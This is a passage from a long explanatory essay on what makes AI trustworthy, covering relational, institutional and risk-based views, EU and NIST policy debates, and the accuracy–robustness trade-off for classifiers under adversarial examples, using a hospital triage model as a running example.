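The locum's trust is calibrated at the moment but still unwarranted, so calibrated and warranted trust are different, though writers often treat them as the same thing. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust.

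### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

A person can't observe trustworthiness directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, the estimate a person forms from cues. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the cues are relevant and available, and on whether the person detects them and uses them correctly.

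For the triage model, one relevant cue is the share of heart attacks it catches in patients over 75. The cue is available only if the supplier publishes the figure, and the nurse is unlikely to detect it if it appears on page 140 of a manual. She also has to interpret it correctly. If she reads a 98.6% detection rate for heart attacks as "the model is right 98.6% of the time", she will trust it too much to detect strokes.

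People also pass their estimates on to others, as Schlicker and colleagues stress. A consultant's approval becomes a cue for the nurses, and one hospital's purchase becomes a cue for the next hospital, so an early mistake can spread widely. Even people who assess the same system disagree. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues' *Trustworthy enough?*, a study of medical agents built on large language models, traced the differences to participants' personal standards, their benchmarks, how they weighed risks against benefits, and their informal theories, among other things. Only some of this variation is error. A patient with a weak heart, for example, has more to lose from a wrong figure and may reasonably hold the model to a higher standard.

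Raising perceived trustworthiness can do harm. Suppose the hospital puts up posters saying that forty other hospitals trust the model. The posters may help by making the consultant a little less wary. But staff who treat children will also see them, and if the model performs poorly on children, the staff's caution was protecting patients. More trust helps only when people trust the model too little, and a general campaign can't reach only those people.

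This is also a reason to be wary of efforts to close what public bodies and technology companies call a "public trust deficit". Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, in *Before and beyond trust*, argue that the focus on trust is ineffective at best. Calling it a deficit presupposes that the public is mistaken. If people distrust a system because it can't do what its developer promises, their distrust is warranted and the developer should fix the system. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, ask developers to provide cues that reflect a model's real attributes and to watch for prominent cues that don't.

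### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers reject the whole discussion because they think people can rely on machines but not trust them. The argument goes back to Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, as distinct from their dependable habits. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) illustrates the difference with a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans his break-in accordingly. The burglar relies on her to leave, but it would be odd to say he trusts her the way a patient in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years.

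Hatherley then reviews the main accounts of what trust adds to reliance and argues that AI satisfies none of them. It has no goodwill, and it can't be motivated by a person's interests because it has no motives. It also can't have obligations. If an AI system's wrong diagnosis kills a patient, people look for someone to blame among the designers, the clinicians and the hospital. He concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that the EU's pursuit of trustworthy AI rests on a conceptual misunderstanding.

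Ryan (2020) also held that people should speak only of reliance on AI, and Freiman has called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) asks what it would mean to feel betrayed by one's car. There is also a practical worry that the word "trust" encourages people to treat AI as human. For example, a nurse who thinks of a triage model as a caring colleague may expect it to notice that a patient is frightened. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes this worry seriously but still uses "trust" in a broad sense.

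Part of this dispute is about word choice. *Keep Trusting*, by Zanotti and colleagues, observes that people commonly say they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist. If NIST replaced "trustworthy" with "reliable" throughout its framework, it would still have to decide whether privacy and fairness belonged on the list, and the nurse would still have to decide when to follow the number. Trust between people may not even be reliance on goodwill. In an example from the philosopher Richard Holton, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

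The argument about responsibility is stronger, because it holds whatever word one uses. A triage model can't be held responsible for a death, which agrees with McClean's comment on NIST's second draft that only a person or an organisation can be accountable.

### Replies that need no goodwill

The philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness doesn't depend on motives. On her view, being trustworthy means not leaving commitments unfulfilled, whatever one's reasons for fulfilling them. Jacovi and colleagues took their idea of a contract partly from her work. But machines don't make promises, so their commitments would have to come from their design. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) shows why that is a problem. A cancer-detection system that wasn't designed to find the most common, simplest tumours could still do everything its design requires, and so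 would count as just as trustworthy as a system that finds them. Contracts have the same weakness. A supplier could promise only that the triage model will return a number within two seconds, and a model that did so would be perfectly trustworthy with respect to that contract.

Simion and Kelp therefore derive a machine's obligations from its functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts benefited their owners by doing so, which helps explain why hearts still exist. A heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning, even though nobody designed it. Artefacts have the functions their designers intended, and often acquire others from a history of useful effects. When the two conflict, the acquired function takes priority. Cancer-detection systems continue to exist because they find tumours, so a system that misses simple ones fails to meet its obligations, whatever its designers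 intended. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as the strength of a system's disposition to meet its obligations, so it comes in degrees, and the context determines how much is enough.

This account also gives a reason for including or excluding a characteristic, which Simion and Kelp think existing lists lack. Explainability matters for a credit-scoring system, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score. They consider it less important to patients in complicated diagnoses, which a layperson would hardly understand anyway. (A triage nurse could understand and use an explanation, so the answer depends on the user as well as the type of system.)

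Kelp and Simion can also respond to the argument about betrayal. In their replies to critics in *Trustworthy AI* (2024), they borrow an example from Hawley. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day, so you can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you have no right to expect it of him. They suggest that trust involves the kind of expectation that a norm supports. A machine's function supplies such norms, so a user can be entitled to expect the machine to work even if it has no feelings.

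The main difficulty with the account is that a system's function can be bad for the user. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that the account extends easily beyond cases like cancer detection. His example is YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that the system would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a killer can be a trustworthy gang member. They hold that moral norms govern how people should use it. This reply is consistent, but it loses much of what made the word "trustworthy" useful, because a viewer who asks whether the system is trustworthy wants to know whether she should rely on it.

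The triage model could have the same problem. If hospitals keep buying such models mainly because they shorten queues, shortening queues becomes part of the function that explains why the models exist, and a model might fulfil that function by giving doubtful cases a low urgency. The philosopher Rune Nyrup proposes deriving a system's obligations from the norms that *should* govern the social practice it is part of. Kelp and Simion object that this could impose moral duties on factory machines. Nyrup's proposal at least takes the patient into account, although someone still has to decide what the norms are.

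*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) treats trust as a measurable property of reliance rather than something added to it. In the paper's example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. He relies on it appropriately, following its correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. But he also studies the documentation, interrupts his colleagues for second opinions and gets a data engineer to build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with far less checking, so they trust the system more. On this account, trust rises as monitoring falls and as the user grows more confident that the system will succeed. A trustworthy system is one whose real capabilities give people reasons to rely on it efficiently.

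Ferrario's account makes no claims about motives, and researchers could test it by changing one capability and measuring how much users rely on the system and check it. He acknowledges that nobody has yet done this systematically. Efficiency and safety can also conflict. A nurse who checks the model less because it has done well is less likely to notice when it gets worse. Ferrario requires reliance to reflect the system's actual capabilities, but someone else must keep measuring those capabilities if the nurse stops.

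In another paper, *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Ferrario argues that a system remains the same through a change only if it keeps its function and its criteria of trustworthiness, and still performs at a compatible level on those criteria. If so, retraining that makes the system sufficiently worse leaves the nurse with a different system under the old name, and the old test report is no longer a reason to rely on the new one.

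### What would change in a list

On the relational view, a characteristic is evidence that a particular person can use to decide whether to rely on a system for a particular purpose. The table applies this view to the triage model.

| Characteristic | What someone relies on | Evidence that could reach that person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A nurse relies on the model to rank heart attacks as urgent | Recent detection rates for patients like hers, shown on the ward |
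| Robustness | A manager relies on it to keep working in a heatwave | Results from the last heatwave |
| Fairness | A patient relies on it not to rank her lower because of her race | Published error rates for large groups of patients of each race |
| Privacy | A patient relies on it to keep her records from her employer | A plain notice of who can open them, with confirmation from an outsider |

A developer could no longer satisfy an entry on the list once for all users. Even an excellent detection rate would give the nurse no reason to rely on the model, because she never sees that rate. Transparency would therefore matter even more than it does in NIST's account. Assessing a system separately for each of a hospital's thousand employees would be too much work, so a standard would have to define groups of users and purposes, and some people would fit their group badly.

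This view would also expose a gap in NIST's list, because none of its seven characteristics corresponds directly to benevolence. Most concern ability, while privacy and fairness cover some of what people mean by integrity. The psychologist Bertram Malle's five elements of trustworthiness, which Mehrotra and colleagues cite, include both benevolence and ethical integrity. TS 5723 also lists integrity, but chiefly in the technical sense used in information security. Liao and Sundar include intention with ability and process among the attributes that cues should reflect.

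A model can have a counterpart to benevolence without being kind. To assess this, one could ask whose interests the developer built the model to serve, and what the model does when those interests conflict with the user's. For the triage model, an assessor could check how heavily the training penalised a missed heart attack compared with a false alarm, and whether the supplier earns a bonus for shorter queues. Some writers propose loyalty as a characteristic for similar reasons. A counterpart to integrity might be that the model applies the same stated rules in daily use as it did in the tests.

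But much of this evidence is about the supplier and the hospital. Fei Song, another of Kelp and Simion's critics, argues that people should trust the whole network around an AI system, in which the humans can have goodwill and the machines need only be reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well.

Patients have a particular reason to care about that network. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as accepting vulnerability, and when they apply this definition to people seeking loans, they add the condition that the applicants have a choice about using the AI. A patient who arrives unconscious cannot make that choice. She is vulnerable to the triage model without having accepted that vulnerability, and whether the nurse's trust is warranted matters more to her than her own opinion.

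## Trustworthiness as a matter of institutions and acceptable risk

Most people affected by AI are in much the same position as the unconscious patient. They don't choose the systems that sort their job applications or set their insurance premiums, and often they don't know these systems exist. In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Knowles and Richards write that the general public "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". A test report on one model does little for them. Some writers therefore look for trustworthiness in the institutions that control AI systems rather than in the systems themselves. Others think risk is the more useful concept, and ask whether a system's risks are acceptable.

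### Why the public can't assess each system

Researchers often describe trust in AI with a model based on the work of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. In this model, a person forms a belief about how trustworthy the other party is, decides to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards argue that members of the public can't complete any of these steps. To form a sound belief about a hospital's triage model, a patient would need expertise and the time to keep monitoring it, and the same for every other system she encounters. To make a decision, she would need to understand the risks. She can't act on her decision, because she has no way to opt out. The supplier of the triage model loses no sales when patients distrust it, as long as the hospital keeps buying, whereas a bakery that sells bad bread loses customers.

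Yet people cope with complicated institutions every day. Hardly any patient checks a doctor's degree. Knowles and Richards explain this with the work of the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who distinguished three dimensions of social structure:

- Signification is the language of symbols that people associate with an institution. A white coat, for example, identifies a doctor.
- Legitimation is the set of norms that members of the institution have to follow. Visible penalties for breaking them keep the norms alive.
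- Domination is the power to control things and people, such as a medical council's power to strike off a doctor.

Trust suffers when any of these breaks down, for instance when everyone knows the rules but nobody who breaks them loses a licence.

Knowles and Richards apply this scheme to what they call "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules and enforcement that organisations making or using AI answer to, rather than the organisations themselves. They argue that people distrust AI mainly because they see so little enforcement, not because they don't understand how it works. The remedy would be documentation written for expert auditors, a body of decisions about particular systems to serve as precedents, and an authority able to remove harmful systems. The public would then not need to trust individual systems.

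Knowles and Richards therefore think that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would *reduce* trust, because it suggests that patients have to understand the model to be safe. They would give explanations to auditors instead, and let patients challenge a system in court and learn who judged it good enough. They offer no experiment to support this, and there is some evidence against it. A review of research on trust by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describes a design workshop on public services in which citizens asked for transparency and explanations.

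Britain is now developing rules of this kind for hospitals. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). If the rules work, British patients could rely on a triage model without knowing which one it is, much as they rely on medicines.

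### Whether the organisation is fit to have the system

The organisation that runs a system matters too, because a regulator can't watch every hospital every day. In *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI*, Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) responded to NIST's request for information on behalf of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They asked NIST to consider the organisation's ability to build a trustworthy system as well as the system's characteristics. They judged that ability by whether the organisation has documented its risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept. If it hasn't, they warned, people may have little reason to trust it with AI, however many of the listed characteristics the system has.

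The hospital's 98% requirement, for example, allows 20 missed heart attacks in every 1,000, and the triage model would miss 14 at its tested rate. Suppose the cardiology ward next door buys a similar model and allows only five. The difference may depend on who happened to attend which meeting, unless the hospital has to state the acceptable risk in writing. Somebody then has to give a reason for the difference, and patients or inspectors can object.

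However, a document is weak evidence of how an organisation behaves. Dzombak and colleagues suggest measuring accountability in a similar way, by whether an organisation has a documented governance structure that assigns accountability to particular roles. A hospital could write both documents and follow neither. Their point about capacity is more convincing. They note a large gap between performing a task under ideal conditions and performing it in the real world, and closing that gap takes people. The monthly count of missed heart attacks protects patients only if the hospital employs someone who compiles it and has the authority to switch the model off.

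NIST adopted part of the suggestion. In version 1.0, it asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerance, but in the guidance on managing risk rather than in the list of characteristics.

### Risk and trustworthiness are different things

In its response to NIST, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2021), a trade association of large technology companies, asked whether the agency was writing a trustworthiness framework or a risk management framework. ITI held that trustworthiness "should not be a proxy for risk management" and is only one part of it. It gave security and privacy as examples of what a focus on trustworthiness might leave out, which is odd because both were among the eight characteristics in NIST's request. Later in the letter, ITI asked NIST to consider situations where trustworthiness *could* be a proxy, but it didn't suggest any.

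ITI had a better argument in its remarks on context. The same algorithm can carry very different risks in different applications, so a list of the algorithm's properties can't settle how risky it is. Trustworthiness alone doesn't determine risk either. A bomb-disposal robot may deserve its operators' trust even though every use of it is dangerous. A triage model that assigns urgency levels at random deserves no trust, but it would pose little risk in a hospital where a doctor examined every patient immediately and ignored the model's output.

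Thinking in terms of risk is useful because it accounts for how bad an error would be, how many people it would affect, and how a system that works perfectly could be misused. It also encourages comparison with the alternative. If tired nurses without the model miss 30 heart attacks in 1,000, a model that misses 14 looks better than it does against a standard of zero.

The companies ITI represents also have an interest in this approach. ITI asked NIST to recognise that some AI risks can't be measured effectively and not to "prohibit AI innovation" for that reason. ITI's distinction between risk and trustworthiness is still sound. But a risk assessment can only estimate that the model will miss 14 heart attacks, and someone must separately judge whether 14 is acceptable.

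### Acceptable to whom

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned uses whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Commission thereby conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They note that the idea was absent from the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI but central to the expert group's 2019 guidelines.

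They object most to who makes the judgement. Officials draw up the list of banned uses, but for high-risk systems, developers would mostly decide which risks are acceptable. The proposal gave no defined role to the people about whom a system makes decisions. The Act as adopted gives them a right to complain and, for many high-risk uses, a right to an explanation. But it still requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without saying who judges it, and for a triage model that will usually be the developer.

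Laux and colleagues also point out that acceptability can't simply produce trust. Studies of risk find that people who trust an institution tend to accept the risks it manages, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust comes first, people must trust the Act before it can make AI's risks acceptable to them. If acceptance comes first, trust depends on how the public sees the risks, and the public may see them very differently from the engineers who assess them.

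Their review of research on AI in public institutions found little evidence that a law could create well-placed trust. Only nine empirical studies met all their criteria, and none had participants from the EU. In one, US residents said they would be less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm were the judge, even though they recognised that it might be quicker and cheaper. In a Japanese study of care plans for people who need nursing, telling respondents that a human was still involved in the decision increased the share who trusted an AI-assisted plan over one made without AI. Laux and colleagues warn that this assurance may raise trust even if the human has almost no influence. For example, a hospital could reassure patients by having a nurse confirm each urgency level with a click, whether or not she has time to look at the patient.

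Their alternative is to treat trustworthiness as a continuing process of checks, communication and accountability, which a label awarded before sale can't replace. Laypeople would depend on impartial intermediaries to do much of the checking. But a developer may choose and pay its own assessor, which could compromise that impartiality. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) likewise attributes the main obstacles to auditing more to economic and organisational relationships than to technology.

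The charge of conflation is somewhat too strong, because the proposal did not reduce trustworthiness to acceptable risk. It also required documentation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable reading, in which risk is a basis for assigning proxies of trustworthiness. One such proxy is the CE marking on a high-risk system, which indicates conformity with the Act. People who can't examine the system can use the marking as a rule of thumb, and regulators oversee the certification behind it. This is close to what Knowles and Richards want. But the marking is only as reliable as the judgements behind it, and it doesn't settle who decides what is acceptable.

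It is hardest to decide how much risk is acceptable when the possible harm is to a person's rights. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulties of regulating AI by risk mainly to risks of this kind. Suppose that 12 of the 14 heart attacks the model misses are in women. The total is still within the hospital's limit of 20, but a limit on the total can't show whether the hospital is treating women unfairly. The EU expert group accepted that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and not open to trade-offs, so no level of risk to them would be acceptable.

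### Who gets to define the word

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of that expert group and became its best-known critic. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reports that the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term, and the final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Of the group's 52 members, 26 came from companies or their lobby associations, and four were ethics experts.

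When the guidelines came out in April 2019, Metzinger attacked the term "trustworthy AI". In an article partly reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called it "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI would just help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. He saw the term as a story for developing future markets, with ethical debate as decoration. Times Higher Education reports that he also accuses companies of cultivating such debates to delay regulation, which he calls "ethics washing".

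He was less hostile to the project than these phrases suggest. In the same article he called the guidelines a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he described the basic European idea as exactly right and explained how ethically trustworthy technology could become Europe's selling point. So he objected mostly to what the group left out and to the lack of binding rules.

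Others support parts of his account. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told Klöver and Fanta that industry participants had been keen to play down the risks. The mathematician Olle Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he isn't an independent witness. As Haggstrom (2019) explains in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the two had worked together on text that didn't make it into the final version.

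Later events only partly support the charge of delay. The debate over ethics may have postponed regulation, but the EU did pass a binding law. That law prohibits some kinds of social scoring, so it gives legal force to one of the deleted red lines.

Mehrotra and colleagues claim, as already quoted, that those with the power to define trustworthiness shape the concept. They mean the companies in which AI development is concentrated, but also dominant countries and technical experts whose authority outweighs other people's experience. They include this claim among the results in their abstract, but it is more an argument than a measured finding. In the body of the paper, it is part of a recommendation, and they support it with a book from 2002. They did observe that the papers they reviewed largely fail to examine who sets the criteria and whose harms count. The White House's instruction to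 NIST to remove certain topics from its framework is a clearer example of such power.

This criticism is useful mainly as a guide to what the lists might be missing. For example, a system for scoring citizens could be accurate, secure and well documented, but no characteristic on NIST's list directly covers whether anyone should build it. The criticism doesn't show that the items already on the lists are wrong, since accuracy helps a patient with chest pain regardless of who listed it or why.

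### Good institutions and bad systems

A trustworthy organisation can release a bad system, which is a problem for the institutional view. A hospital with a careful board, a published risk appetite and an honest supplier could still use a triage model that misses heart attacks in women because it was trained on old records that understated their chest pain. Even though everyone behaved well, a woman with chest pain would have reason not to rely on the model's score. Good institutions make such failures less likely and speed up repairs, but she needs to know about the model ranking her now.

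Trust in AI as an institution is also too coarse to help her judge whether one hospital's model is better than another's, because it covers every system under the same rules. Knowles and Richards would reply that she shouldn't have to judge this, because auditors will already have removed the bad models. But an auditor can remove a bad model only after testing it for accuracy, fairness and so on. The institutional view therefore presupposes the checkable properties that standards bodies list, and adds an account of who checks them and what happens if a system fails.

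The causal test of Jacovi and colleagues suggests that the patient's trust can be warranted even if she leaves the checking to others, as long as it depends, through however many people, on the model's real ability. For example, an update might cut the detection rate to 85%. If the regulator would notice and withdraw the model, and she relies on hospital AI only because the regulator does such things, her trust is warranted even though she has never heard of the model. If the regulator merely files reports, her trust is no better founded than the locum's. Knowles and Richards similarly ask for rules that somebody visibly enforces. But they deliberately leave "trustworthy" undefined and expect its meaning to develop along with the rules, so their account is better at explaining how the public comes to trust AI than when AI deserves that trust.

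### One incident on each of the three views

A recent criminal case in California illustrates the differences. A former Costa Mesa police officer pleaded guilty to illegally accessing confidential law enforcement databases to track romantic rivals, an ex-girlfriend and his wife. He reportedly used Flock Safety's licence-plate reader system to follow a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners, according to Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). The company's cameras photograph passing cars, and its software reads the plates so that police can search for where a car has been.

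Someone who sees trustworthiness as a set of checkable properties would look for the requirement that the system failed to meet. That requirement probably concerned privacy or security rather than accuracy, since a system that misread plates would have been of little use to him. An assessor would ask whether the software demanded a case number for each search, and whether it raised an alert when one officer kept looking up the same car. If the specification required only a valid password, the system may have met it in full, and the failure would then lie in the specification.

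On the relational view, the answer depends on who relied on the system and for what. The officer relied on it to find a car, and if it found the car, it kept that commitment. Residents who accept the cameras rely on a different commitment, that police will search only for police purposes, and his search broke it. Their trust was unwarranted if it would have been the same whether or not anyone checked the searches. The woman he followed may never have trusted the system at all, so an account based on trust has trouble describing the wrong done to her. Dzombak and colleagues had anticipated this gap when they told NIST to distinguish a user's trust in a system's recommendations from the judgement of the community it affects, with police use of face recognition as their example.

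On the institutional view, the main failure was in controlling the officers who can search the data. An investigator would ask how long the searches went on before anyone noticed, who had decided that the risk of such misuse was acceptable, and whether the people who drive past the cameras had any say. The guilty plea counts partly in the institutions' favour, because Knowles and Richards think public trust requires visible punishment, among other things. But the plea came after the harm, and one conviction can't show how many similar searches remain undetected.

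The institutional reading fits this case best, because the harm came from how a police officer used a tool that apparently worked. But two of the most practical remedies, a required case number and an automatic alert for repeated searches, are changes to the software and would need testing.

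## How accuracy and robustness relate

Under any view of trustworthiness, testing a system usually begins with accuracy and robustness. NIST warns that the two can be in tension but doesn't explain when. That depends largely on what "robustness" means, because researchers use the word for two different things.

Robustness to attack is how well a system performs when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to cause mistakes. A patient who exaggerates his symptoms to jump the queue is attacking the triage model in this sense. Robustness to distribution shift is how well a system performs when its inputs come from a different setting than its training data, though nobody is trying to cause mistakes. A heatwave or a move to a sister hospital would cause this kind of shift.

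NIST's definition of robustness fits distribution shift better than adversarial examples, since NIST treats "generalizability" as a synonym. It mentions adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations designed to cause a mistake) under security. But the best-known evidence for a tension between robustness and accuracy concerns adversarial examples.

### Standard error and robust error

The definitions below follow *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). Let X be an input, Y its correct label and f a classifier, a model that assigns labels to inputs.

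- Standard error = Pr[ f(X) ≠ Y ]. This is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- Robust error = Pr[ f(X′) ≠ Y for some X′ within distance ε of X ]. This is the share of inputs for which some permitted change, possibly none at all, leads to a wrong answer.

The limit ε is the most an attacker can change an input. In most image research, it limits how much each pixel value can differ from the original, often to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice. Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are each one minus the corresponding error.

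Suppose a triage model correctly assigns level 2 to a patient with a pulse of 101, but would have assigned level 4 at a pulse of 99. If the robustness test allows the pulse to change by two beats, this patient counts as a success for standard accuracy and a failure for robust accuracy.

Robust error is never smaller than standard error, because an attacker may also leave an input unchanged. A model with 90% robust accuracy therefore has at least 90% standard accuracy on the same inputs. But the model with the highest standard accuracy may not be the one that best withstands attack, so a developer choosing a model may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

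To test robustness to a distribution shift, a tester measures standard error again on inputs from the new setting. The error can be lower than before, for example if the sister hospital has easier cases.

### An example in which the two must conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that no classifier can perform both very accurately and robustly. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is a small number η if the label is +1 and −η if it is −1.

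With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier using only the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. If the label is +1, she subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, and their mean drops from 0.03 to −0.03, exactly as if the label were −1. The averaging classifier is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

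A cleverer classifier can't escape the problem either. The argument is easiest to follow with 1,000 inputs and a classifier that has 99% standard accuracy:

1. The strong feature is right for 950 of the inputs and wrong for 50.
2. The classifier may make at most 10 mistakes. Among the 50 inputs with a wrong strong feature, it can therefore follow that feature at most 10 times, or one time in five. Otherwise it must follow the weak features.
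3. The attacker makes the weak features of every input resemble those of the opposite label. For 950 inputs, the strong feature is now right and the weak ones point the wrong way.
4. The classifier can't tell these 950 inputs from the kind in step 2, because in both cases the strong and weak features disagree. It follows the strong feature at most one time in five, so it gets at most 190 of them right.
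5. For the other 50 inputs, all the features now point to the wrong label. A classifier could get some of these right only by going against all the evidence, which would cost it far more ordinary mistakes than it gained. The maximum is therefore 190 out of 1,000, or 19%.

In general, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, giving up one percentage point of standard accuracy raises this limit by 19 percentage points.

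| Standard accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures (last row). More training data wouldn't change the table, because the conflict comes from the task.

But the example depends on three assumptions: the strong feature is imperfect, the remaining information comes from many features that are each nearly useless, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η. If the changes were limited to less than η, the weak features would still point to the right label on average.

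### Whether real data force the conflict

Zhang and colleagues showed that robust error is the sum of two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs, like the patient with a pulse of 101, that the classifier labels correctly but would mislabel after some permitted change. These inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label switches. If no correctly classified input lay near the boundary, standard and robust error would be equal, so the definitions alone don't create a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

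Accuracy and robustness can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into short segments of length ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every point correctly has 0% standard error but 100% robust error, because an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has 50% standard error and 50% robust error.

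That second classifier is perfectly robust if robustness means maintaining a level of performance, as it does in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. A triage model that assigns level 3 to every patient is also perfectly robust in this sense, because an attack can hardly make its performance worse. Reporting accuracy under the changed conditions is therefore better than reporting the size of the drop.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real image data are that close together. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they compared each training image with every training image of a different class. The closest pair differed by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. After they set aside a handful of duplicates and noisy images, the ratio was about three for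 photographs of house numbers, seven for handwritten digits and 36 for a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

A classifier can have perfect standard and robust accuracy if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An attacker who changes an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues point out that the task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation, because its features are noisy and its classes overlap.

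This is a good argument that image data don't force the conflict, but it doesn't show how to train such a classifier. That would require knowing where each class lies, including images that nobody has collected yet. With the most robust method that Yang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, a network reached about 99% standard and 91% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 84% and 49% on new images. A network with ordinary training had 94% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy on new images. The robust network's shortfall on new images was therefore mostly a failure to generalise. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On the house numbers, this raised one method's standard accuracy from 92% to 94% and its robust accuracy from 54% to 62%.

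The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of data. The triage model can receive identical inputs for two patients when one has a heart attack and the other has indigestion, so no distance separates the classes. How much accuracy the model must give up for robustness therefore has to be measured on the hospital's own records rather than on benchmark photographs.

More recent theory partly supports the optimists. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that if a classifier can take any shape, the most robust one has a decision boundary close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the ideal boundary is smooth. The result requires the data to have a clear best boundary, and it limits the distance between boundaries rather than the number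 of mistakes. The finite-data version also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features.

The 19% limit in the earlier example applies to *any* classifier, so a more flexible classifier can't remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness there, although Morris and colleagues describe the example as one about linear classifiers, which add up weighted features.

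### What robustness costs image classifiers now

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the permitted change to the input that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to handle it. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with changes limited to 8/255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 42% but lowered standard accuracy from 92% to 80%. On handwritten digits with a small limit, it raised robust accuracy from 29% to 95% without lowering standard accuracy. They also found that it can improve standard accuracy when training examples are scarce.

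Both numbers have since improved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists a 2018 model with 87.1% standard and 44.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The leading model, from 2024, has 93.7% and 73.7%, and was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the leading model has only 75.2% standard and 42.7% robust accuracy.

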